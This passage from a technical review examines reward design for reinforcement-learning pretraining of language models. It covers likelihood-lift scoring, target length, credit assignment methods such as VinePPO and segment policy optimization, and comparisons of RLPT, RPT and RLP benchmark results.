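The prompt encourages the scorer to copy the forecast, so a perfect forecast makes every real token almost certain. When a forecast is nearly perfect, a run of matching tokens can lead the scorer to assign high probability to further matches. If the real text then differs slightly from the forecast, the scorer gives the real token a much lower probability than it would have without a forecast. Ranard found that a few such tokens often dominated the average.

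The bridge example shows the effect, with invented probabilities for each word of the real sentence.

| Real word | No forecast | Forecast: different | Forecast: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| bridge | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| will | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| stay | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| closed | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| for | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| six | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| weeks | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
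| Average log-probability | −1.42 | −0.87 | −1.05 |
| Average, clipped at −2 | −1.26 | −0.26 | −0.81 |

After the three-week forecast, the word "six" accounts for 99% of the total loss. If the probability of "six" fell to one in 100,000, the forecast would score worse than no forecast at all, even though it gets seven words right.

Ranard clips each token's log-probability at −2, so every token with a probability below about 13.5% gets the same penalty. This makes sense for equations, where a deviation is often harmless. In one test, the real ending was X + A + B and the forecast was X + B + A. The scorer gave A a low probability, but after "X + A +" it gave B a probability of 0.993, compared with 0.644 without a forecast. Clipping limits the penalty for A so that it doesn't obscure the improvement on B.

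However, clipping can't distinguish a harmless deviation from a serious one. In the bridge example, it raises the paraphrase's lift only from 0.37 to 0.45, but it raises the three-week forecast's lift from 0.55 to 1.00 because it limits the penalty on "six", the most important word in the sentence. Weighting the tokens could help. Direct Reasoning Optimization, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between rollouts, which would probably include "six".

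### Does the forecast beat nearby text?

A scorer might do better with a forecast only because it has more text about the same subject. Ranard therefore compares each forecast with a control in which the scorer instead reads about the same number of characters from the passage just before the equation. The table shows the average lift over this control, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer.

| Model writing the forecast | Unclipped | Clipped at −2 |
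|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.134 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | −0.048 | 0.108 |

With clipping, every model beats the control, and GPT-5.5 does better when it reasons first. Without clipping, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts look worse than nearby text. A second scorer, Kimi K2.6, ranks the models in the same order.

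The measured benefit of a forecast depends heavily on the control. On a subset of 731 endings, GPT-5.5's forecasts improved the clipped score by 0.298 over an empty forecast. Nearby text alone improved it by 0.096, and three times as much nearby text improved it by 0.164. Ranard also created a tougher control by fine-tuning the scorer to make the best use of nearby text. On papers the scorer hadn't trained on, GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this control, but GPT-5.4 nano's didn't.

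These are averages over many equations, and individual comparisons are much noisier. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, GPT-5.5's average score was slightly higher with high effort than with medium effort, but high effort scored higher on only 39% of the endings. This noise would matter more in training than in a benchmark, because GRPO ranks a handful of rollouts for one passage at a time. Ranard did not train a model with the score, so its value as a reward is untested.

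The next table gives the scores for the four bridge predictions, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and that both REFINE rewards cover eight tokens. The cosine scores for the paraphrase and the different prediction are estimates based on the published examples.

| Scoring rule | Identical | Paraphrase | Longer | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared words | 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
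| REFINE, exact match by position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| REFINE, cosine similarity | 1 | low | 1 | high |
| Judge, strict rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge, prefix rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped likelihood lift | 1.25 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Only the judge with the prefix rule gets all four right. JEPO and *GeneralThinker* have no row because they discard the prediction and reward the thought that came before it.

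### How long should the target be?

Ranard argues that very short and very long targets both give noisy scores. A model can reason correctly about a very short target and still get no credit because it chose a different opening word, as in the palpigrade puzzle. As targets get very long, the number of valid continuations grows so quickly that it becomes unclear which forecast is closer to the real text. An equation ending of moderate length may avoid both problems.

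Ranard's experiment with longer passages supports the second half of this argument. It used 661 continuations from 40 papers, mostly prose mixed with equations. The lift was largest when the scorer counted only the start of the real continuation. As the scorer counted more, the lift shrank and the differences between GPT-5.5's levels of reasoning effort became less clear. Hwang and colleagues similarly found with REFINE that longer predictions had lower cosine rewards, which also varied less.

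The best target length probably depends on how the reward works. A judge that gives a single point for the whole prediction becomes much stricter as the number of separate statements in the target grows. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of predicting each statement, independently of the others. With one statement, all eight rollouts fail about 6% of the time. With two, they all fail 47% of the time, and with three, 80%. RLPT's limits of 16 and 256 tokens don't control the number of statements, since a 40-token sentence can contain one or five. The prefix rule reduces the problem by letting the model stop early, but this also lets it skip the harder statements.

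A likelihood reward can use a longer target with less extra compute. Generating the thought takes most of the compute, and scoring another 50 real tokens takes only one more pass through the network. It therefore makes sense to score at least to the end of the sentence, so that the reward includes words like "six" that depend on the reasoning. Once the thought no longer helps, extra tokens mostly add noise from the writer's choice of words.

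## Which tokens should get the credit for a correct segment?

In RLPT, the model may write hundreds of tokens of thought and then a whole sentence before the judge returns a single yes or no. Basic GRPO turns that verdict into one advantage and applies it to every token in the rollout. It does not identify which tokens caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

### One verdict for every token

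In the bridge story from the last section, the real next sentence is "The bridge will stay closed for six weeks." Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and only one earns the point. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failed rollout gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The successful thought has four sentences and ends with the prediction "It should reopen in six weeks." Some of the failed thoughts contain the same sentences. The sum of the advantages of all the rollouts that contain a sentence shows roughly how strongly training on this group reinforces that sentence.

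| Sentence in the successful thought | Failures that also contain it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| This is a news story about a bridge. | 7 | 0 |
| Cracked cables are unsafe, so the bridge will stay closed. | 6 | 0.38 |
| Replacing two cables should take about six weeks. | 0 | 2.65 |
| News stories use short sentences. | 1 | 2.27 |

The remark about short sentences did not help produce the answer, but it gets six times as much credit as the inference about safety. Six other rollouts also made that inference and then guessed the wrong number of weeks, which nearly cancelled its credit.

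Accidents like this cancel out over many groups. If a useless sentence appears in half of all rollouts, whether they succeed or not, its total averages zero. But in a single group with one success, its total is typically about 1.4 above or below zero. A useful sentence that appears in 80% of successes and 45% of failures has a total that averages only 0.93, so it is hard to tell from one group which of the two sentences helped.

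Each training step in RLPT covers hundreds of contexts, which should be enough to average out the noise for general habits, such as starting a thought with a summary. Averaging helps much less with an inference that fits only one passage, because RLPT used each context for a single group.

### What does a single verdict reinforce on average?

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that chooses one of several fixed operations at each step. A checker sees only the final output, and training uses only the successful rollouts. They prove that the average update makes a choice more likely if the following ratio is above one, and less likely if it is below one:

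ρ = P(success if the model makes this choice) / P(success if it doesn't)

By Bayes' rule, a choice that the model makes in a share p of all rollouts appears in a share pρ / (pρ + 1 − p) of the successful ones, where ρ is the success rate with the choice divided by the success rate without it. Suppose the model makes a certain inference in 20% of rollouts and succeeds 10% of the time with it and 5% of the time without it. Then ρ = 2, and the inference appears in 33% of the successes, so training on them makes it more common. A useless remark has ρ = 1, so it is equally common among the successes, and training on them doesn't change its frequency on average.

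A single reward can be enough to teach a chain of steps. Barzilai and colleagues show that when the right choice has a clear advantage at every step, training finds the correct chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on wrong steps, and a weak starting model makes this more likely.

In the puzzle about the palpigrades' legs, for example, a model that is bad at division might choose the right child only 10% of the time after working out the remainders, but 20% of the time if it guesses one of the five. Then ρ is 0.5 for doing the division, so the average update makes the model less likely to do it. A better way of splitting the credit among the tokens wouldn't fix this, because doing the division lowers this model's chance of a reward.

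### Longer targets leave fewer useful groups

GRPO gets a training signal from a group of samples only if their rewards differ. Suppose the reward requires an exact match and the model gets each token right with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Target length (tokens) | Chance of an exact match | Groups of eight that all fail | Groups of eight that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 0% | 43% |
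| 5 | 59% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% | about 0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | about 0% |

Going from one token to five makes more groups useful, because a single token is often too easy. Beyond five tokens, failures quickly outnumber successes. Real text is less even than this, with many nearly certain tokens and a few hard ones. A 20-token sentence in which 18 tokens have probability 0.99 and two have probability 0.35 has about a 10% chance of an exact match, and the two hard tokens cause most of the failures.

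RLPT's judge accepts paraphrases, but successes are still rare. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no success and so provide no training signal. RLPT reported an even higher share for Qwen3-1.7B, 70% or more, despite the lenient prefix rule.

The average reward in those runs was about 0.1 or below. If every passage had a 10% success rate, only 43% of the groups would fail completely. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of passages, so RLPT learns mostly from passages where the model already gets up to a third of its predictions right on average.

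Using larger groups is an inefficient way to get more groups that include a success. At a 5% success rate, a group of 32 rollouts of one passage includes a success 81% of the time, which averages 0.81 useful groups. Splitting the same 32 rollouts evenly across four passages produces 1.35 useful groups on average.

### Credit within the target and within the thought

Suppose one of the seven failed rollouts predicts "The bridge will stay closed for three weeks." Seven of the eight words are right, but the judge rejects the sentence, so GRPO gives all eight an advantage of −0.38. The model can only learn from other rollouts that "three" was wrong.

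A likelihood reward avoids this problem within the target because it sums a separate term for each token of the real sentence. If the update includes the ordinary next-token loss on the target, the word "six" has its own loss and gradient, so a poor prediction of "six" doesn't penalize the other seven words.

In the recipe example, a thought raised the log-probability of "two large eggs" by 1.85, of which 1.39 came from "large". We can tell from this which word became easier to predict, but not which part of the thought made it easier. The policy gradient weights every token in the thought by the same 1.85, so a remark about the writer's tone gets as much credit as a remark about the size of the batter. *RLP*, which rewards a thought for the information it gives about one token, also gives every token in the thought equal credit.

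A longer target can make this worse. To predict one token, the model needs only the part of its thought that bears on that token. Predicting a sentence may depend on several inferences, and a single score can't show that the model got two right and one wrong.

### REFINE compares different positions

REFINE doesn't generate a thought, so it only has to assign credit among five predicted tokens. But it compares continuations from eight different positions, so a poor continuation at an easy position can get a higher advantage than a good one at a hard position.

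Examples from Hwang and colleagues show this can happen. They scored four predictions for each of six passages. The best prediction for "very laid back lodge" was "great place to stay", which scored 0.535. The worst prediction for "screen washer fluid are" was "screen washing and dipping", which scored 0.555. If both came from the same document, the nonsensical second prediction would get the higher advantage.

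Differences between passages account for about a third of the variance in the scores across all 24 predictions. Chance alone would produce more than half of that third, because each passage has only four predictions. Most of the variation is between predictions for the same passage, so the confusion may be milder than the worst case suggests, although six passages are very few to judge from.

These comparisons should still push training in roughly the right direction on average. REFINE subtracts a mean from each position's score, and that score makes up an eighth of the mean, but this only shrinks the update by an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias that is probably small.

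REFINE could still make the model's probabilities more peaked at easy positions and flatter at hard ones, because nearly every continuation at an easy position gets a positive advantage, much like the constant reward that Choshen and colleagues tried in machine translation. Sampling several continuations at each position and comparing only those would avoid this, but REFINE's training steps are already 11 to 23 times slower than next-token training.

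One experiment suggests that REFINE can work without precise credit. Hwang and colleagues also trained with only two positions per document. Standardising two scores always turns the higher into +1 and the lower into −1, whether they differ by 0.01 or by 0.5, so the model learns only which of two unrelated positions scored higher. LaCT still averaged 16.5 on LongBench, compared with 16.9 with eight positions and 13.5 with next-token training. DeltaNet gained less than LaCT with eight positions, and kept about half of that gain with two. Either very crude credit is enough for LaCT, or most of its gain comes from something other than the content of the reward. Training with random scores would help distinguish these explanations.

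REFINE could also assign finer credit within the target with almost no extra computation. It already computes a similarity for each of the five tokens, but averages them and gives every token the same advantage. Since a token can't affect the ones before it, REFINE could credit each token only with its own similarity and those of the tokens after it.

### Starting again from the middle of a thought

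A direct way to measure the value of a step is to see how often the model succeeds when it continues from that point. This is hard in most reinforcement learning settings. A robot, for example, can't easily return to the middle of a movement. With text, the program only has to feed the unfinished rollout back to the model.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's value model. At the end of each reasoning step, the model writes K fresh continuations, usually nine, and their average reward is the estimated value V of that point. The advantage of a step is the change in value across it:

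A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Every token in the step gets this advantage. The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them.

Applied to the successful bridge rollout, the method might give the following results. The counts are invented.

| Point in the rollout | Successful continuations out of nine | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
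| Before the thought | 1 | – |
| After "news story about a bridge" | 1 | 0 |
| After "cracked cables are unsafe" | 2 | 0.11 |
| After "about six weeks" | 8 | 0.67 |
| After "short sentences" | 8 | 0 |
| After the prediction | judged correct | 0.11 |

The advantages add up to 0.89, the difference between the final reward of 1 and the starting value of 1/9. Most of the credit goes to the sentence that settles on six weeks, and the remark about short sentences gets none. But a value near 0.5 estimated from nine continuations has a standard error of about 0.17, so the 0.11 for the inference about safety could easily be noise.

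Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics with two models, and it beat PPO and GRPO in every case. They also found that most steps in a model's solutions hardly change its chance of success, so GRPO must be giving most of its credit to steps that made little difference.

For most of training, PPO's value model, which is supposed to solve this problem, picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as random guessing would. The researchers sampled the five steps from the same point and used 256 continuations of each to find out which was best. The value model's overall fit to the rewards looked good, so the usual check would have missed this failure.

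VinePPO's training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's with the 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter one. But it needed fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and about two-thirds of the time with the larger one.

These savings may not carry over to predicted sentences, since these experiments all used questions with checkable answers. If a thought has ten steps, nine continuations at each would add 90 to every rollout and 720 to a group of eight, and a judge would have to assess each one for RLPT. Sparse rewards are also a problem. If the chance of success from some point is 5%, all nine continuations fail 63% of the time, which makes the estimated value zero. But a group in which all eight rollouts failed can still be useful. If some continuations from the middle of a failed rollout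 succeed, they show that the model was on the right track and help locate where it went wrong.

### Fewer and better places to stop

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to place the stopping points where they are most informative. Its segments are parts of the model's own output, not targets from a document. The model's chance of success can hardly change over a stretch of text where it was almost certain of every token, so the method ends a segment after every five cutpoints, which are tokens the model gave a low probability. It estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does.

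The method also uses a mask so that only the low-probability tokens in a segment receive that segment's advantage. Guo and colleagues tested the two parts separately on GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment values | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The full method beats plain GRPO by 11 points, but adding the mask alone to GRPO accounts for 7.9 of those points. The mask needs no extra continuations, only the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. When both methods use the mask, the segment values add the remaining 3.1 points. Segments with two cutpoints each did slightly better than longer ones with five, and segments with 100 did much worse.

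For long chains of thought, a second version arranges the rollouts in a tree. The model writes six openings of 30 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 30 tokens, and completes each of those in six ways, which makes 216 full answers. The value of a branch is the average reward of the answers that continue from it, and its advantage is calculated by comparing that value with those of the other branches at the same fork. This amounts to running GRPO at every fork, and training can use all the samples instead of discarding most of them.

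On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.6% with answers limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scored 84.8%, compared with 84.0% for GRPO. Finer credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens. That could matter for predicted sentences, where the thoughts take most of the compute.

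All the rewards in these experiments came from checked mathematical answers. The mask would be easy to add to RLPT but might work less well there. An improbable token in a mathematical solution often marks a decision about how to proceed, while one in a predicted sentence may only mark a choice between equivalent phrases such as "stay closed" and "remain shut".

With a likelihood reward, the program can estimate values inside a thought using less compute. It could stop after each sentence and compute the probability of the real target, without generating anything. If the target's log-probability jumps after "about six weeks", that sentence gets the credit. But this measures only a sentence's immediate effect. In the palpigrade puzzle, setting up the equation might not make the real target more probable until the model has done the division. Estimating values from fresh continuations would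 credit the equation earlier, because the continuations include the division.

### Learning to score unfinished thoughts

Another approach is to train a model to predict the value of each step, which removes the need for fresh continuations during training. A process reward model does this by scoring every step. It is usually trained on labels from people or other models that mark each step as right or wrong. Such labels would be hard to define for predicted text. For example, the step "News stories use short sentences" may be true but not help predict how long the bridge will stay closed.

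Implicit process reward models avoid step labels by learning from final results. They score each token in proportion to log(π_φ/π_ref), where π_φ is the token's probability under the model being trained and π_ref is its probability under a fixed model. Training makes the total score of a response high if the answer was right and low if it was wrong. Because training depends only on the total, a score of 3 over three steps could be split as 1 + 1 + 1 or 5 − 4 + 2, and training does not favor the first.

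Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train the score at every point in the response instead of only at the end. After t tokens, the score is:

v(t) = (β/t) · Σ log(π_φ/π_ref), summed over the first t tokens

Here β is a constant. Training pushes v(t) up at every t for a successful response and down at every t for a failed one. This doesn't assume that every step in a successful response was good, because a remark that is equally common in successes and failures gets pushed both ways and ends up with little effect on the score. The credit for a token is the change it makes to the running sum.

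This also scores tokens that the model could have written but did not. A second method, DistRL, uses these scores to update the probabilities of several likely alternatives at each position without any additional rollouts. In the bridge example, it could raise the probability of "six" in a rollout that contained "three", if the scoring model had learned to score "six" higher.

On a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 39.1 out of 100, compared with 25.4 for an ordinary implicit process reward model. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. In reinforcement learning, GRPO with the new scores reached 16.3% average accuracy, compared with 14.0% for GRPO with a reward model trained on preferences. DistRL, which also updates the alternatives the model did not write, reached 16.7%, so the extra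 updates added little.

Gao and colleagues train on reasoning problems with checkable answers. A judge's verdicts on predicted sentences could supply the same kind of labels, but most of the labels would be failures. The scoring model would also have to work on passages it had never seen, and Kazemnejad and colleagues think this is where PPO's value model goes wrong. The scoring model would need constant retraining too, because the value of an unfinished thought depends on how well the language model can currently finish it.

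### Using the real text to find the important tokens

In next-segment prediction, the training program always has the right answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use this kind of information to decide where the credit should go. After the model has written a response, their method runs it through the model twice more, once with the checker's information added to the prompt and once without. At each token, it measures how much the information changes the model's predicted probabilities. This distance, q, is between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the token's advantage by a weight:

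w = (1 − β) + β · q / (average q over the response)

The setting β, a different constant from the one in the previous formula, controls how much of the credit is distributed according to q. The weights average one, so they redistribute the response's credit without changing the total.

For the three-week prediction, the added information would be the real sentence. Suppose q is 0.3 at "three" and 0.1 at each of the other seven words, and β is 0.5. The average q is 0.125, so "three" gets a weight of 1.7 and each of the others gets 0.9. The advantage of −0.38 becomes −0.64 for "three" and −0.34 for each of the others.

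Zhai and colleagues tested the method on writing database queries, following instructions with several constraints, and calling software tools. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 71.6% for a method that spreads each reward evenly over the response. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 67.3% to 68.6%. The gains on following instructions were about one point.

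These tasks all have automatic checks, but the method would need little change for predicted sentences, since one of its checks already compares the model's query with a reference query. The method also requires no extra text generation. However, a large q shows only that the real text would have changed the model's choice at that token, not that the choice affected the result. For example, if the model writes "only two cables are cracked" in a thought and then concludes that repairs will be quick, knowing about the six weeks might change the conclusion but not the earlier statement, even if that statement caused the wrong conclusion.

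### Updating blocks or whole outputs

Other methods change the unit of the update but not the advantage. For each token, PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Once the ratio moves too far in the direction of the update, usually above about 1.2 or below 0.8, the token stops contributing. This keeps a batch of rollouts from changing the model too much.

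Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, argue that a single decision, such as defining a variable, often takes several tokens. Their method, multi-token policy optimization (MPO), therefore uses a ratio for a block of K tokens. Multiplying the K separate ratios would make the result swing too widely, so they take a weighted average of the logarithms:

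R = exp(Σ βₙ log rₙ), where the weights βₙ add up to one

In practice, a block's ratio depends mostly on its first token. With the paper's best settings on MATH, a block has five tokens, and the first carries about 82% of the weight. If the first token has a ratio of 1.3 and the other four have ratios of 1, the block's ratio is 1.24, which is still over the usual limit.

On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, three models scored 39.0%, 59.8% and 80.5% with PPO and 40.3%, 64.0% and 84.1% with MPO, gains of two, seven and six problems. On MATH, accuracy was 77.1% with blocks of two tokens, 75.3% with three and 78.9% with five, so it did not rise steadily with block length. All the tests checked answers or programs.

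Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) goes further and uses one ratio for the whole output. Xu and colleagues say it makes training more stable and efficient, but they consider a whole output too large a unit for reasoning. Neither method helps find the useful sentence in a thought. With GRPO's advantages, the sentence "News stories use short sentences" would still get 2.65 in the successful rollout, whatever the block size.

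They might not even make much difference to the stability of RLPT. In the first version of RLPT, Li and colleagues updated the model only on rollouts it had just generated. The model being updated was therefore the same as the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio was 1 and there was nothing to limit.

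## Do segment rewards beat single-token rewards in direct comparison?

Li and colleagues compared RLPT's sentence reward with both single-token methods, RPT and RLP, on Qwen3-1.7B. RLPT had the highest average score, 3.6 points above RPT and 5.0 above RLP. The table also includes the cold-start model from which the RLPT and RPT runs began. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Cold start | RLPT | RPT | RLP |
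|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.39 | 61.28 | 55.09 | 52.18 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 38.70 | 41.68 | 35.40 | 30.80 |
| GPQA (science) | 19.19 | 26.01 | 20.33 | 27.02 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 8.33 | 7.08 | 7.50 | 5.02 |
| MATH500 (competition) | 62.85 | 66.45 | 62.63 | 58.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.02 | 77.20 | 77.65 | 74.48 |
| AMC23 (competition) | 30.31 | 35.00 | 28.75 | 31.25 |
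| Minerva (university level) | 24.45 | 26.06 | 24.54 | 21.19 |
| Average | 40.03 | 42.59 | 38.99 | 37.55 |

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. They consider a sentence a more efficient unit to train on because it contains many tokens, and they think predicting a sentence generally takes deeper reasoning than predicting a token.

The efficiency argument holds when the goal is to cover a whole text. The billion tokens used for RLPT contain 9 million usable sentences, so a model that reasons once per sentence needs over a hundred times fewer thoughts than one that reasons before every token. But RLPT stopped after 6% of those sentences, so coverage didn't limit it. With a fixed number of rollouts, how much the model can learn from each one matters more. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, however long the prediction, and less if the answer is nearly always no.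 It contains about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, roughly what RLPT reached on this model, and about 0.79 bits at the 24% that Dong and colleagues' much larger model reached on hard tokens.

Deeper reasoning doesn't seem to explain the result, because RLPT's lead is not clearest on problems that need many steps. RLPT leads RPT by about six points on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AMC23, but is slightly behind on GSM8K and AIME 2025. The AIME result is nearly useless here, because RLPT got 17 correct answers in 240 attempts and RPT got 18. The three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA) account for almost two-thirds of RLPT's lead. RPT's GPQA score is below chance, as the cold start's was, so part of the GPQA gap may just reflect invalid answers.

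All eight tests consist of exam questions with one correct answer. They measure how well each kind of training carries over to exams, but not which method makes a model better at predicting what comes next in a text. Li and colleagues ran the three-way comparison only at 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of their experiments has 8 billion.

### What else differed between the three methods?

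The length of the target was one of many differences.

| | RLPT | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Cold start | Cold start | Base model |
| Target | Next sentence | Next token | Next token |
| Positions | Starts of sentences | Tokens with entropy above 1.0 | One random token per document |
| Scoring | Judge accepts paraphrases | Exact match | Gain in log-probability |
| Rollouts per position | 8 | 8 | 16 |
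| Training text | Tencent's web text | Tencent's web text | NVIDIA's papers, textbooks and web pages |
| Source of the scores | Tencent's tests | Tencent's tests | NVIDIA's tests |

Li and colleagues copied the RLP scores from *RLP* rather than training a model with the method themselves. In *RLP*, training began from the base model without a cold start. The cold start alone reached 40.03%, 2.5 points above RLP, so about half of RLPT's lead over RLP existed before the model began training on sentence prediction. RLP might also have improved the cold-start model, since its advantage survived later fine-tuning in NVIDIA's experiments.

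Li and colleagues state that all three methods used the same evaluation setting, but the two laboratories got different scores for the same untrained model. On GSM8K, for example, Tencent measured 58.9% and NVIDIA 54.2%. The averages over the eight tests are closer, at 29.2% and 30.3%, so the discrepancy probably doesn't explain a five-point gap, but it makes the differences on individual tests hard to interpret.

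They also describe the amount of training data as equal, but only the number of tokens available to each method, one billion, was the same. RLPT made predictions at about 524,000 positions. RLP would have used about 600,000 positions for a billion tokens at the rate of its shorter runs, with twice as many rollouts per position as RLPT. So a lack of training examples doesn't seem to explain why RLP did worse.

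The comparison with RPT is better controlled because Li and colleagues trained the RPT model themselves, with the same starting point and settings. RPT left the model 1.0 point below the cold start, while RLPT raised it by 2.6 points, which together account for RLPT's 3.6-point lead. Nearly all of RPT's loss was on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 4.3 and 3.3 points. Its average on the other six tests hardly changed.

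Dong and colleagues had found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, where RPT raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score by about two points. They began with a strong reasoning model and trained it on mathematical solutions. A small model may rarely guess an uncertain token correctly after reasoning, as Tang, Jiang and colleagues found with another version of Qwen3-1.7B, and many groups of sampled answers then give no training signal. Li and colleagues don't report how often their RPT model guessed correctly in training, so it's unclear whether single-token targets failed or this run had too little training signal to learn from.

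Other reproductions of RPT have also had mixed results. Tian and colleagues concluded that it "does not substantially outperform the base model" at predicting tokens. NVIDIA tested RPT on the Qwen3-1.7B base model and found that it raised the average score by about seven points when the training data was mathematics, but by only about one when the data was mixed reasoning problems. A weak result for RPT on web text is therefore plausible, but RPT's performance depends so much on the data that one run can't establish how good single-token rewards are.

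### Does the lead hold up elsewhere?

A second comparison comes from the fine-tuning study by Tang, Fang and colleagues, which tested RPT and the sentence reward on the same model and mathematical text. After RLVR, the sentence reward scored 0.6 points lower than RPT.

This difference is too small to favour single tokens, but it also doesn't support the idea that sentences are generally better. The two methods started from the same model but still differed in their choice of positions and their scoring. Mathematical text may suit RPT, since the next token is often a number or symbol determined by a correct calculation. The 30-billion-parameter model had also already learned from long reasoning traces, so a sentence reward may have had less left to teach it. RLPT's advantage could depend on the small model, the web text or the absence of RLVR, since the two experiments differ in all three.

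More recent methods with longer targets have mostly been aimed at other comparisons. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train a model on eight-token continuations without a thought. A frozen copy of the model turns each continuation ŷ, and the real text y, into a list of numbers φ that represents its features. The reward is:

r = 2 · φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 · average of φ(ŷ) · φ(ŷ′) over the other continuations ŷ′

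The first term rewards similarity to the real text. The second lowers the reward for continuations that resemble the model's other attempts, which discourages the model from always giving the same safe answer. REFINE's cosine reward has no such penalty.

On coding and translation, this method did better than ordinary fine-tuning and about as well as RLVR. Its outputs also matched the features of real text more closely at lengths well beyond eight tokens, so a target may not need to be as long as the text it is meant to improve.

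Jelassi and colleagues also analyse the single-token case. If the features only identify the token, the method minimises the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones. Log-loss has the same optimum, so a one-token version would train the model towards the same target. With rich enough features, scoring longer continuations also has this optimum, but it can penalise errors across a whole sequence that a one-token score misses during training. This is a reason to expect longer continuations to help, but the main experiments compare the method with fine-tuning and RLVR, not with its one-token version.

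Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use continuations of 128 tokens and a judge that evaluates quality, safety and factual accuracy. The judge can rate the model's version, or another model's rewrite, above the real text. When they continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way, it beat one trained on next-token prediction in up to 86.3% of comparisons of overall quality. A single-token version of this reward would make little sense, because one token can rarely be judged safe or accurate. For such goals, there is reason to score segments whether or not doing so trains reasoning better.

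### What happens when only the length changes?

Comparing rewards within one method avoids many of these confounding differences. Dong and colleagues tried a version of RPT that checks only the first token of a prediction. It performed about as well as the prefix reward, which also requires any later tokens to match. But they prompted the model for only the next token, so most predictions would get the same score under both rules. The result therefore can't show whether asking for a longer prediction would help.

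They also tried giving wrong tokens partial credit equal to the probability the model gave them. Suppose the real token is " size", and in a group of eight rollouts six predict " magnitude" with a probability of 0.4 and two predict " strength" with a probability of 0.1. All eight are wrong, so the ordinary reward produces no update. With partial credit, GRPO gives " magnitude" an advantage of +0.58 and " strength" an advantage of −1.73, which trains the model to predict " magnitude" even more often. Another version prevents this by giving partial credit only in groups with at least one correct prediction.

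Dong and colleagues report that all these versions generally performed about as well as the prefix reward, but give no figures. They take this as a sign that RPT is robust to the choice of reward. It could equally mean that their experiments weren't sensitive enough to distinguish a sensible reward from one that sometimes reinforces confident errors. In that case, the experiments might also have missed a modest benefit from longer targets.

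REFINE provides a cleaner test because Hwang and colleagues varied the length of the continuation while keeping the same kind of reward. Scores peaked at five tokens and fell at seven, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that the cosine reward becomes less sharp over longer continuations, where it varies less. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself make the updates smaller. But if good and bad continuations become harder to tell apart, more of each advantage is noise. The peak at five tokens may therefore result from a limitation of the cosine score, and a judge that recognises paraphrases might make longer continuations useful. Hwang and colleagues also think the best length depends on the passage, and suggest adjusting it during training.

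In Quiet-STaR, too, scoring a second token brought a small gain, but scoring more tokens brought no further gain. Neither method scored segments nearly as long as RLPT's sentences, which have at least 16 tokens.

### How much compute does the sentence reward need?

Li and colleagues put one pass of RLPT over their data at 26,126 GPU hours on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 51 for next-token training. RLPT therefore uses about 512 times as much GPU time, roughly ten seconds per sentence. They call this overhead a fundamental limitation.

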